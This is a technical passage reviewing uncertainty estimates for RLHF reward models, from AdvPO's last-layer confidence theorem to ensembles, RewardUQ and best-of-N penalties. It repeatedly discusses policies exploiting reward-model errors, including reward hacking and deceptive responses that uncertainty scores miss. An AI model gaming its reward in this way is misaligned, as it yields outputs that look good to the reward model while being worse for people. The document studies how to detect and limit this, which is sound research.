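and the squared score in the direction $(1,0)$ is 100. Repeating the comparison 1,000 times would lower the theorem's squared score to 0.0005 and leave the difference-based one at 100.

The error enters the proof through an inequality that Zhang and colleagues take over from the generalised linear model:

$$(\hat v-v^*)^\top M(\hat v-v^*)\le\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\,G^\top M^{-1}G .$$

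$G$ is the sum of the embeddings, each weighted by the difference between the probabilities that $\hat v$ and $v^*$ assign to that response, and $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic curve. Suppose $\hat v=v^*+(10,0)$. Both responses' rewards then rise by 10, so the predicted probabilities stay the same and $G$ is zero. The inequality would require the left-hand side to be at most zero, but it is $100\times2.01=201$. The inequality fails because Li, Lu and Zhou's $\mu$ depends on one feature vector, while the probability in a comparison depends on two.

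For any pair of embeddings,

$$e^ce^{c\top}+e^re^{r\top}=\tfrac12(e^c-e^r)(e^c-e^r)^\top+\tfrac12(e^c+e^r)(e^c+e^r)^\top .$$

$M$ therefore contains half of the information from the differences, plus an equally weighted part from the sums, about which the labels give no information. So the theorem's score is at most $\sqrt2$ times the difference-based score with regulariser $2\lambda$, but it can be smaller by any factor.

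A large data set doesn't necessarily remove the problem, and neither does fitting the scale. Suppose there are 50,000 comparisons, and consider two directions in the embedding. In the first, all responses have an entry close to 1, and the two responses in a pair typically differ by 0.1. Politeness might be such a direction if one model wrote all the responses. In the second, one response in each pair has the entry 1 and the other has −1.

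| | Theorem's score | Difference-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Entries near 1, typical difference 0.1 | 0.0032 | 0.0447 |
| Entries 1 and −1, difference 2 | 0.0032 | 0.0022 |

The theorem assigns both directions the same uncertainty, but the data determine one 20 times as precisely as the other, so no single multiplier can correct both uncertainties.

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the matrix of differences. They assume a known, fixed embedding and a true reward that is exactly linear in it, with weights of length at most $B$. In the notation used here, their bound on the estimation error is

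$$\sqrt{(\hat v-v^*)^\top M_\Delta(\hat v-v^*)}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}+\lambda B^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences they allow, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. They also prove that choosing responses by the estimated reward alone can fail. A pessimistic policy, which uses the lowest reward compatible with the bound, comes close to the best possible rate if the data cover the relevant directions. Their result needs neither infinite width nor a positive definite kernel matrix. They note that in InstructGPT, OpenAI's system for training language models on human comparisons, reward training could also change the embedding, so the assumption of a fixed embedding simplifies what developers do.

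### The slope of the logistic curve

The radius $b$ in Zhang and colleagues' theorem is proportional to $1/\kappa$. The slope of the logistic curve is $P(1-P)$, which falls quickly as the reward difference grows. The linearised Laplace approximation weights each comparison by this same factor.

| Reward difference | Slope | 1/slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 |
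| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

Li, Lu and Zhou require $\kappa$ to be strictly positive and define it as the smallest slope for features of length at most 1 and weights within distance 1 of the true ones. Zhang and colleagues write only that $\kappa\ge0$, which would allow an infinite radius. They also don't limit the length of the embeddings. If two embeddings differ by a vector of length 10, weights at distance 1 from the true ones can change the reward difference by 10, and $1/\kappa$ is at least 22,000. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 would prevent changes this large, but $\kappa$ would still depend on the largest true reward difference.

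Better analyses depend less on the worst-case slope. *A Tractable Online Learning Algorithm for the Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandit* (2020) uses the local slope of each choice and obtains regret of order $d\sqrt T+1/\kappa$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas $1/\kappa$ multiplied $\sqrt T$ in earlier bounds. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) applies the last-layer approach to binary preferences and includes each outcome's estimated variance in its training loss. For a logistic model, that variance equals the slope. Either paper would be a closer starting point for a theorem about reward models than Neural-LinUCB with numerical rewards.

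In practice, Zhang and colleagues try 1, 5, 10 and 15 for $b^2$ (so $b$ is between 1 and 3.9) instead of calculating $\kappa$ or $b$. They choose the value with the highest reward on validation prompts, among those for which the uncertainty stabilises late in policy training. They say that a very large radius makes the policy too cautious, that a small one may exclude the true reward, and that the right $\delta$ is hard to know in advance. This is a sensible way to tune a penalty, but it doesn't measure coverage, so the chosen radius has no known confidence level.

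### The max-min objective and reference responses

Zhang and colleagues use the interval in a method called adversarial policy optimisation, or AdvPO. The policy maximises its expected reward under the least favourable last-layer weights in the ellipsoid $(v-\hat v)^\top M(v-\hat v)\le b^2$. The objective also subtracts the reward of a reference response to each prompt, such as a good answer written by a person. If $g$ is the policy's average embedding minus the average embedding of the references, the minimum over the ellipsoid is

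$$g^\top\hat v-b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

The policy maximises this quantity minus the usual penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

The penalty applies to the average embedding, not to each response. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is never more pessimistic than averaging the penalties of single responses with the same ellipsoid. For example, if the policy moves by $(0,1)$ from the reference on half the prompts and by $(0,-1)$ on the other half, $g$ is zero and so is the penalty. An error in the weight of that direction would raise the reward on one half and lower it by the same amount on the other, leaving the average unchanged. This argument covers only errors in the last-layer weights, and remainders from the earlier layers need not cancel. Some prompts may also get much worse responses than the model predicts.

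Subtracting a reference removes part of the problem with single embeddings. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the reference has the embedding $(1,-1)$ and the policy's response has $(1,1)$. The shared first entry cancels, and $g$ is $(0,2)$. The squared score is 1.99 with $M$ and 1.00 with $M_\Delta$, so the theorem's penalty is conservative. More generally, anything an embedding contains about the prompt alone drops out of $g$, as it should, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

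But if the policy writes a response with the embedding $(2,-1)$, $g$ is $(1,0)$ and the squared scores are again 0.5 and 100. The reference doesn't help here because the policy has changed a property that no comparison tested, and $M$ still includes the shared entries as if they were evidence about that property. AdvPO would have to use $M_\Delta$ instead of $M$ to penalise this change properly.

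Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for using references, which is to keep the policy from becoming too pessimistic. Their argument assumes that the references have a positive true reward on average, which comparisons can't confirm. In the example, the reference's reward depends on the weight of the first entry, and the comparison provides no information about that weight. The subtraction is useful whatever the sign of that reward.

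### The case for using the theorem anyway

Zhang and colleagues defend the assumptions by citing Malladi and colleagues' work on fine-tuning, which they say made similar assumptions and was effective. That work somewhat supports the claim that fine-tuning can be nearly linear, but its theorem excludes newly initialised output layers and its experiments don't test coverage. Even if fine-tuning were exactly linear, the sum would still be over single embeddings rather than differences.

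Their better argument is that most of the uncertainty on unfamiliar responses may lie in the last-layer weights, because those weights are learned only from the preference data, whereas the language model learns its embedding from an enormous amount of text. They cite experiments in which refitting only the last layer on a little clean data made networks much less dependent on misleading correlations. In other experiments they cite, a strong model fine-tuned on a weaker model's noisy labels still had embeddings that supported good classification once researchers fitted the last layer to correct labels.

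These results make a small remainder plausible, because they show that embeddings often contain the information a linear layer needs. But good classification doesn't bound the reward error, and a policy may, as it is optimised, produce responses for which the linear relationship no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that including intermediate layers might give more accurate estimates.

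Zhang and colleagues also rely on experiments with a simulated true reward, in which their scores rose as the reward model's error grew. If the scores track errors on policy responses, a developer can use them without the theorem. That would support treating the formula as a useful estimate with a fitted scale, as they do when they tune $b$.

### An interval that holds for a fixed embedding

A similar theorem holds if the developer fixes the embedding before using the labels. The developer could freeze the pretrained model, or use the earlier data split and refit only the last layer on the second half of the comparisons. Assume that the new labels are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward difference between two responses to the same prompt is $\Delta^\top v^*$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their embeddings and $v^*$ has length at most $B$.

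Let $M_\Delta=\lambda I+\sum_i\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest logistic slope that weights of length at most $B$ can produce on the training comparisons. The developer fits $\hat v$ by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus $\tfrac12\gamma\lambda\|v\|^2$, subject to the same limit on its length. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following then holds for all pairs of responses:

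$$\big|\Delta^\top(\hat v-v^*)\big|\le\beta\sqrt{\Delta^\top M_\Delta^{-1}\Delta},\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{2\gamma}\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}+2\ln(1/\delta)}+\sqrt\lambda\,B .$$

The proof starts from the curvature of the loss, which is at least $\gamma M_\Delta$ everywhere between $\hat v$ and $v^*$. The gradient at $v^*$ therefore bounds the distance between them. This gradient contains label noise and a bias from the penalty. The noise is sub-Gaussian with $\nu=1/2$ because each label is 0 or 1, and the bias contributes $\sqrt\lambda\,B$. The result has the same form as Zhu and colleagues' bound.

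This interval requires no assumption about width or the NTK. It covers all pairs at once because the random event involves only $\hat v$. It therefore also holds for responses that a policy finds by optimising against the reward model, as long as their true reward differences are linear in the frozen embedding. NeuralUCB's guarantee doesn't extend to such responses.

The resulting radius is large. For an embedding with 4,096 entries, 95% confidence and reward differences of at most 2, the first term of $\beta$ is 313, about 80 times the largest radius Zhang and colleagues tried. With the 50,000 comparisons from the table, the confidence interval for a change of 1 in the well-tested direction has a half-width of 0.70, which is still informative. In the direction where paired responses hardly differ, the half-width is 14. If the embedding differences varied in only 100 directions, the first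 term would fall to about 56 and the half-widths to 0.13 and 2.5.

The bound can also allow for a reward that is not exactly linear. If the linear formula's error on each training difference is at most $\varepsilon$, then $\beta$ increases by $\varepsilon\sqrt n/(4\gamma)$ for $n$ comparisons. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 50,000 comparisons, that adds 53 to the radius of 313. The interval for a new pair must also widen by the formula's error on that pair. A developer needs an independent measure of true reward to know this error for responses from an optimised policy.

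## Whether the uncertainty scores track reward-model error in experiments

An uncertainty score can be useful for a reward model even if the theorem behind it does not apply. Experiments can test a score in four ways:

- Ranking: whether responses with higher scores tend to have larger reward errors.
- Coverage: whether intervals built from the scores contain the true reward at the stated rate.
- Unfamiliar responses: whether the score rises on kinds of text that were absent from the training comparisons.
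- Optimisation: whether a policy trained to avoid uncertain rewards writes better responses.

A score can do well on ranking errors and badly on interval coverage, or the reverse. If every score were exactly a tenth of the reward error, the ranking would be perfect, but an interval extending two scores on either side of the predicted reward would never contain the true reward. Conversely, conformal prediction gives intervals with the stated coverage even if the scores are unrelated to the errors.

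### AdvPO's score and a simulated true reward

Researchers can't observe the true reward of a response, so they often simulate it. They train a large "gold" reward model on human comparisons, relabel the comparisons with it, and train a smaller proxy reward model on the new labels. They then treat the gold model's score as the true reward.

Zhang and colleagues used this set-up in 2024 to test the last-layer score from their theorem. The gold models had 13 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models and policies had 7 billion. The data sets were Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the gold scores and then flipped 30% of them at random. They trained a policy against the proxy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm,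 and left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to provoke severe overoptimisation.

The proxy reward rose throughout, while the gold reward eventually fell. The uncertainty score increased with the gap between the two on both data sets. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ensemble of three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, roughly the same total size. The models' disagreement followed the gap less closely, especially on TL;DR, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not help. A Gaussian process fitted to the embeddings of 2,000 training examples did about as well as the last-layer score on Anthropic HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when the gold and proxy rewards still agreed.

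This is evidence that the score can warn of overoptimisation, but weaker evidence about individual responses. The gap and the score both grew during training, and anything else that grew steadily, such as the step number, would also correlate with the gap. A stricter test would compare responses from the same training step and check whether those with higher uncertainty scores had larger errors.

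The flipped labels also cause an error that the score cannot measure. If the gold model gives response $A$ a lead of 2 over response $B$, $A$ should win 88% of comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped, $A$ wins only 65%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.63. With more data, the proxy's estimate of the lead would converge to 0.63 and its uncertainty would shrink, but the error of 1.37 would remain.

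Training with AdvPO, which directly penalises uncertainty, kept the gold reward high and the policy closer to its starting point. The average uncertainty of the policy's responses also stayed stable, but because of that penalty, this is not independent evidence that the uncertainty scores are reliable. The gold reward is better evidence, although an ordinary penalty on distance from the starting model might also have kept it from falling as much.

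### What the reference responses contributed

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with their order swapped. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. This time they trained all the policies with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

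The table gives the percentages of prompts on which the method named first won, tied and lost. "Per-response penalty" means ordinary PPO with each response's own last-layer uncertainty subtracted from its reward.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
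| AdvPO against per-response penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Per-response penalty against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

On TL;DR, most of AdvPO's advantage over PPO comes from the reference responses. Its lead falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them, a drop of about three quarters on the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model. Without references, AdvPO lost to the full method by 57 points, the same margin as plain PPO, so this indirect comparison shows no benefit from the uncertainty penalty alone.

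The per-response penalty did better than that, beating PPO directly and losing to AdvPO by only 37 points. Zhang and colleagues had proved that AdvPO's penalty on the average embedding is less pessimistic than per-response penalties, and they expected this to make it more effective. Without references, it seems to have been less effective on TL;DR.

The references made less difference on Anthropic HH, where their quality varied. AdvPO led PPO by 11 points and led PPO with references by 10.5. With so few prompts, these leads are uncertain. If each comparison that had a winner were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as AdvPO's against PPO with references would occur about 7% of the time on Anthropic HH and 12% on TL;DR. Together, the two results still favour AdvPO somewhat.

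References help ordinary PPO, which is surprising because a reference response's score does not depend on the policy, so subtracting it from the objective does not change which policy is best. They presumably help by making training steadier, since prompts on which all responses score highly no longer dominate the updates.

The choice of final model may also have favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint that the reward model scored highest on validation data, which is risky when overoptimisation is the problem. For AdvPO, they looked for a checkpoint with high reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty. PPO might have done better under the second rule.

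These experiments support using the last-layer score as a training signal, but they do not show that its intervals contain the true reward at the stated rate. Zhang and colleagues tuned the radius for policy performance and did not report coverage.

### Ensembles and errors that all members share

Before AdvPO, most work on overoptimisation used ensembles. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the members' rewards, which were taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the last two, which are more conservative, substantially reduced overoptimisation, especially with noisy labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that members from separate pretraining runs worked better than members that differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles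 did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members shared some flaws.

The same review describes an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022), who trained ensembles on resampled comparisons and used disagreement among the members to choose which new comparisons to label. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the disagreement was only weakly related to the model's error. They attributed this partly to the members being similar because they were fine-tuned from the same language model.

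Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't measure the error they share. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 is common to all members and 0.1 is specific to that member. The members then disagree with a standard deviation of 0.32, but averaging many of them leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.95. A nominal 95% interval based on the disagreement therefore contains the truth 49% of the time. Scaling the intervals by a fitted multiplier would correct the average coverage, but if the shared error is largest on different responses from the individual errors, the ranking of responses by uncertainty would still be wrong.

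Ensemble members can also disagree about something irrelevant, the zero point of the reward, which comparisons do not determine. One member might score two responses 5 and 3 while another scores them 1 and −1. Both put the first response ahead by 2, yet the standard deviation across members is 2.8 for each response. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore adds a penalty that keeps the rewards centred on zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

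### Comparing methods on held-out comparisons

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, is a systematic comparison of four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model's embedding
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters
- a single fine-tuned model with 20 random dropout masks
- a Bayesian linear layer on a frozen embedding

The Bayesian linear layer is the closest to the kernel formulas. Its matrix is a sum of outer products of embedding differences, which is the right form for comparisons, but it leaves out the logistic slopes to save computation.

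*RewardUQ* started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The adapters and dropout needed more compute, so *RewardUQ* tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Training used three preference data sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the final evaluation used RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which reward models pick the better of two responses.

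The Bayesian linear layer had the highest overall score in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one training set. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with frozen embeddings did considerably better when they started from a Skywork model than from a general one. With a general model, they did worse than the two methods that fine-tune the language model, which depend less on the quality of the initial embedding.

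This agrees with the earlier analysis of what the last layer leaves out, because a general language model's embedding may lack features that reward training would have added.

*RewardUQ*'s overall score measures a mixture of accuracy and confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes:

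$$\frac{c}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{e}{(1-w)+0.2w},$$

where $w$ is the share of correct predictions, and $c$ and $e$ are the shares that are confidently right and confidently wrong. Consider a reward model that is right 80% of the time, with intervals that make it confident about half its correct predictions and a fifth of its mistakes. Its score is 0.37. Shrinking all the intervals to zero width would make every prediction confident and raise the score to 0.40. A high score is therefore not a sign of adequate intervals.

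A separate measure checks the bounds on the predicted preference probabilities. It groups comparisons with similar upper bounds and records how far the observed share of wins exceeds the average bound. For two representative Qwen3 models, this error was below 0.01 for every method. However, the measure does not penalise intervals for being too wide, so bounds of 0% and 100% on every comparison would give an error of zero.

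*RewardUQ* also combines intervals in a way that makes the bounds wide. To get the largest plausible reward difference, it subtracts the lower end for one response from the upper end for the other, as if their errors could not cancel. In the earlier example with embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each reward has an uncertainty of about 10, almost all of it from the shared first entry. Adding the two gives about 20, while the uncertainty of the reward difference is only 1. Bounds this wide would rarely exclude the true difference, but they would also hide most of what the model had learned from the comparisons.

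### Label noise and unfamiliar text

Another approach trains the reward model to output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give each response a Gaussian reward distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. They train both on ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the two distributions. For the uncertainty score, they calculate how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. If two distributions have the same standard deviation, their overlap is

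$$e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(8\sigma^2)},$$

which is 1 when the means are equal.

In a test of label noise, the average uncertainty score rose as more of the training comparisons were reversed, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell as the reversed preference became the consistent one. The average score was 0.031 on familiar chat responses and between 0.046 and 0.065 on five data sets unlike the training data, which covered mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. These averages show that the score responds to unfamiliar text, but not that it ranks errors within any data set.

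The design gives some reason to doubt that the scores track reward-model error. A single comparison can't show whether the reward difference is large with a wide distribution or smaller with a narrow one. For instance, a mean difference of 2 with a variance of 4 predicts a 78% preference, and so does a difference of 1.25 with no variance. The spread mainly models noise in people's choices, and the training loss doesn't force it to grow where data are scarce.

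The overlap score can also give extreme rewards low uncertainty. If $\sigma=1$ for every response, two responses whose rewards differ by 2 have an overlap of 0.61, and two whose rewards differ by 6 have an overlap of 0.01. A policy that inflates its reward might therefore lower its measured uncertainty, unless the reward model also predicts a wider distribution for the inflated response. During policy training, Sun and colleagues compare each response with up to 10,000 recent ones, which reduces this problem because the comparison group changes with the policy.

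The method nevertheless did well under optimisation. Sun and colleagues split the preference data in half, trained the proxy reward model on one half, and trained a second reward model on the other to serve as the simulated truth. With an ordinary proxy, the simulated true reward began to fall after about 1,500 PPO steps. A five-model ensemble delayed the decline slightly. With the probabilistic model, the simulated true reward reached a higher maximum and did not begin to fall until about 3,000 steps.

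That test probably underestimates overoptimisation, because both halves come from the same data sets. Both reward models would learn any bias that the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, so the evaluation would count exploiting that bias as an improvement.

### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-$N$ sampling is a simpler form of optimisation that involves no policy training. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. On problems with known answers, researchers can check whether the chosen response is correct without a gold model.

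In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) test a penalty related to random network distillation. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from the reward. They train it only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also test it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $N$ and at $N=512$.

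| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. This is strong evidence of practical benefit, since correct answers to math problems are a much better standard than another reward model's scores. It is weaker evidence that the penalty measures uncertainty about the reward. A measure of that uncertainty alone would contain no information about which answer was correct, but on the two harder sets, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical response worked better than combining it with the reward model.

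One example in the paper suggests a reason. The reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution first out of 1,000, although the solution did not give its answer in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The training responses usually followed the format, so the predictor had learned to reproduce features of well-formed answers, and such answers were more often correct. A correct answer in an unusual style would receive the same kind of penalty.

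The predictor's target features also matter. When Yu and colleagues used a random network as the target, as in ordinary random network distillation, accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when the target was the reward model's own features. In the infinite-width limit, the random target gives the variance of an ensemble, so the version with the closer theoretical link to ensembles performed worse. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but slightly lower final accuracy, perhaps because they also reproduced the features of unusual responses.

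### How large the penalty should be

All these methods need a rule for turning uncertainty into a lower reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a theoretical paper from June 2026, derives one by letting an adversary replace the believed reward distribution with a worse one, at a cost that grows with the change. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

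where the expectation is over the reward distribution for one response. A small $\beta$ makes changes cheap for the adversary. The paper sets $\beta$ equal to the weight of the usual penalty on the policy's distance from its starting model, but notes that the two could differ.

The three ensemble rules that Coste and colleagues compared all follow from this formula. $\tilde r$ approaches the average reward as $\beta$ grows and the lowest reward as $\beta$ goes to zero. For a Gaussian distribution, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. If eight members of an ensemble give a response a reward of 2 and two give it −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

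| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the variance penalty gives a reward far below anything that a member of the ensemble predicted.

The formula removes a tuning parameter, but it requires uncertainties of the right absolute size. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for the distance penalty on human preferences, the variance coefficient is 10. A standard deviation of 0.5 then lowers the reward by 2.5, but if it is estimated as 0.25, the reward falls by only 0.63. *A Unifying Lens* acknowledges that calibration is essential for this reason, and suggests that freely tuned coefficients may have been compensating for poor calibration. Small ensembles make the problem worse, because the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71% with five members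 and 100% with three.

The paper also shows that uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. A different derivation, which averages over the possible rewards without an adversary, reverses the signs and gives uncertain responses a bonus. The reason to subtract uncertainty has to be that we expect optimisation to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Why optimisation is harder than held-out data

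A reward model's errors don't affect which responses appear in a held-out test set. But optimisation favours responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learned models of an environment: an agent that searches for the highest predicted return can find the places where the prediction is wrong.

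Picking the response with the highest score can sharply reduce coverage, even when every interval has correct coverage before selection. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses with independent Gaussian errors, a 95% interval contains the true reward of a randomly chosen response 95% of the time. For the highest-scoring response, the figure is only 8%, because that response has the largest of the 100 errors, which usually exceeds half the interval's width. Choosing by the lower end of the interval would select the same response, since all the intervals are equally wide.

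A penalty can help when the widths differ, but it has to be large. Suppose half of the 100 responses have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3, and the uncertainty scores are exactly right. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring response almost always comes from the noisier half. If we subtract two standard deviations, which gives roughly the lower end of a 95% interval, the winner still comes from the noisier half about 60% of the time. Subtracting three reduces this to about 15%. The right multiplier therefore depends on how many responses the optimisation effectively searches through, which we can't learn from a calibration set of ordinary responses.

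Best-of-$N$ can make any response at most $N$ times as likely as it was under the original model, so the share of selected responses that the intervals miss is at most $N$ times the original share. For this bound to guarantee 95% coverage at $N=512$, the intervals would need to miss fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, and responses that the original model would almost never have written can become common.

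The calculations so far assume that the uncertainty scores are correct. Errors that the score does not reflect are more dangerous, because an uncertainty penalty steers the policy towards them. If a reward model overvalues two habits equally but the score is high for only one, the penalty reduces the reward for that habit and leaves the reward for the other unchanged. This can happen when all members of an ensemble learn the same bias from the labels, or when the embedding does not represent the difference between a good response and a deceptive one.

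*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the reward error. A penalty would be reliable if this assumption held, but experiments need to test whether it does.

Caution during one stage of training may not carry over to the next, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed data set can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own responses. This contradicts the common assumption that a more conservative starting point is always safer, but it does not directly concern interval-based penalties, because conservatism in that work means staying close to a reference model.

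### Measured coverage

None of the language-model reward experiments above reports how often an interval contained the true reward. *RewardUQ* checks one-sided bounds on preference probabilities. The scores of Sun and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues would have to be converted into intervals for the true reward before their coverage could be measured.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) measures coverage in simulations with a known reward function. Its nominal 95% intervals for the learned reward contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they became shorter with more data. This is good evidence for the statistical method under controlled conditions, but it doesn't show whether coverage would hold with human labels, a reward outside the assumed model, or responses from an optimised policy.

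A theorem in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) guarantees coverage for individual kinds of input, not just on average, as the calibration set grows. It assumes that the model learns the correct quantiles of the reward distribution, that this distribution has a single peak, and that calibration and test examples are independent draws from the same source. Policy training violates the last assumption unless the developer keeps collecting calibration examples from the current policy.

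The gold-model set-up could provide the missing measurement without new human labels. At several points during policy training, a researcher could pair the policy's responses with reference responses, compute the gold reward difference for each pair, and count how many differences fall inside the proxy's intervals. Using differences avoids the arbitrary zero points of the two models, and leaving out the random label flips keeps the models' scales comparable. With 400 pairs at each point, the standard error would be about one percentage point if the true coverage were 95%. The result might still be too favourable, because the proxy can probably imitate a gold model built from the same kind of network more easily than it can imitate human judgment.
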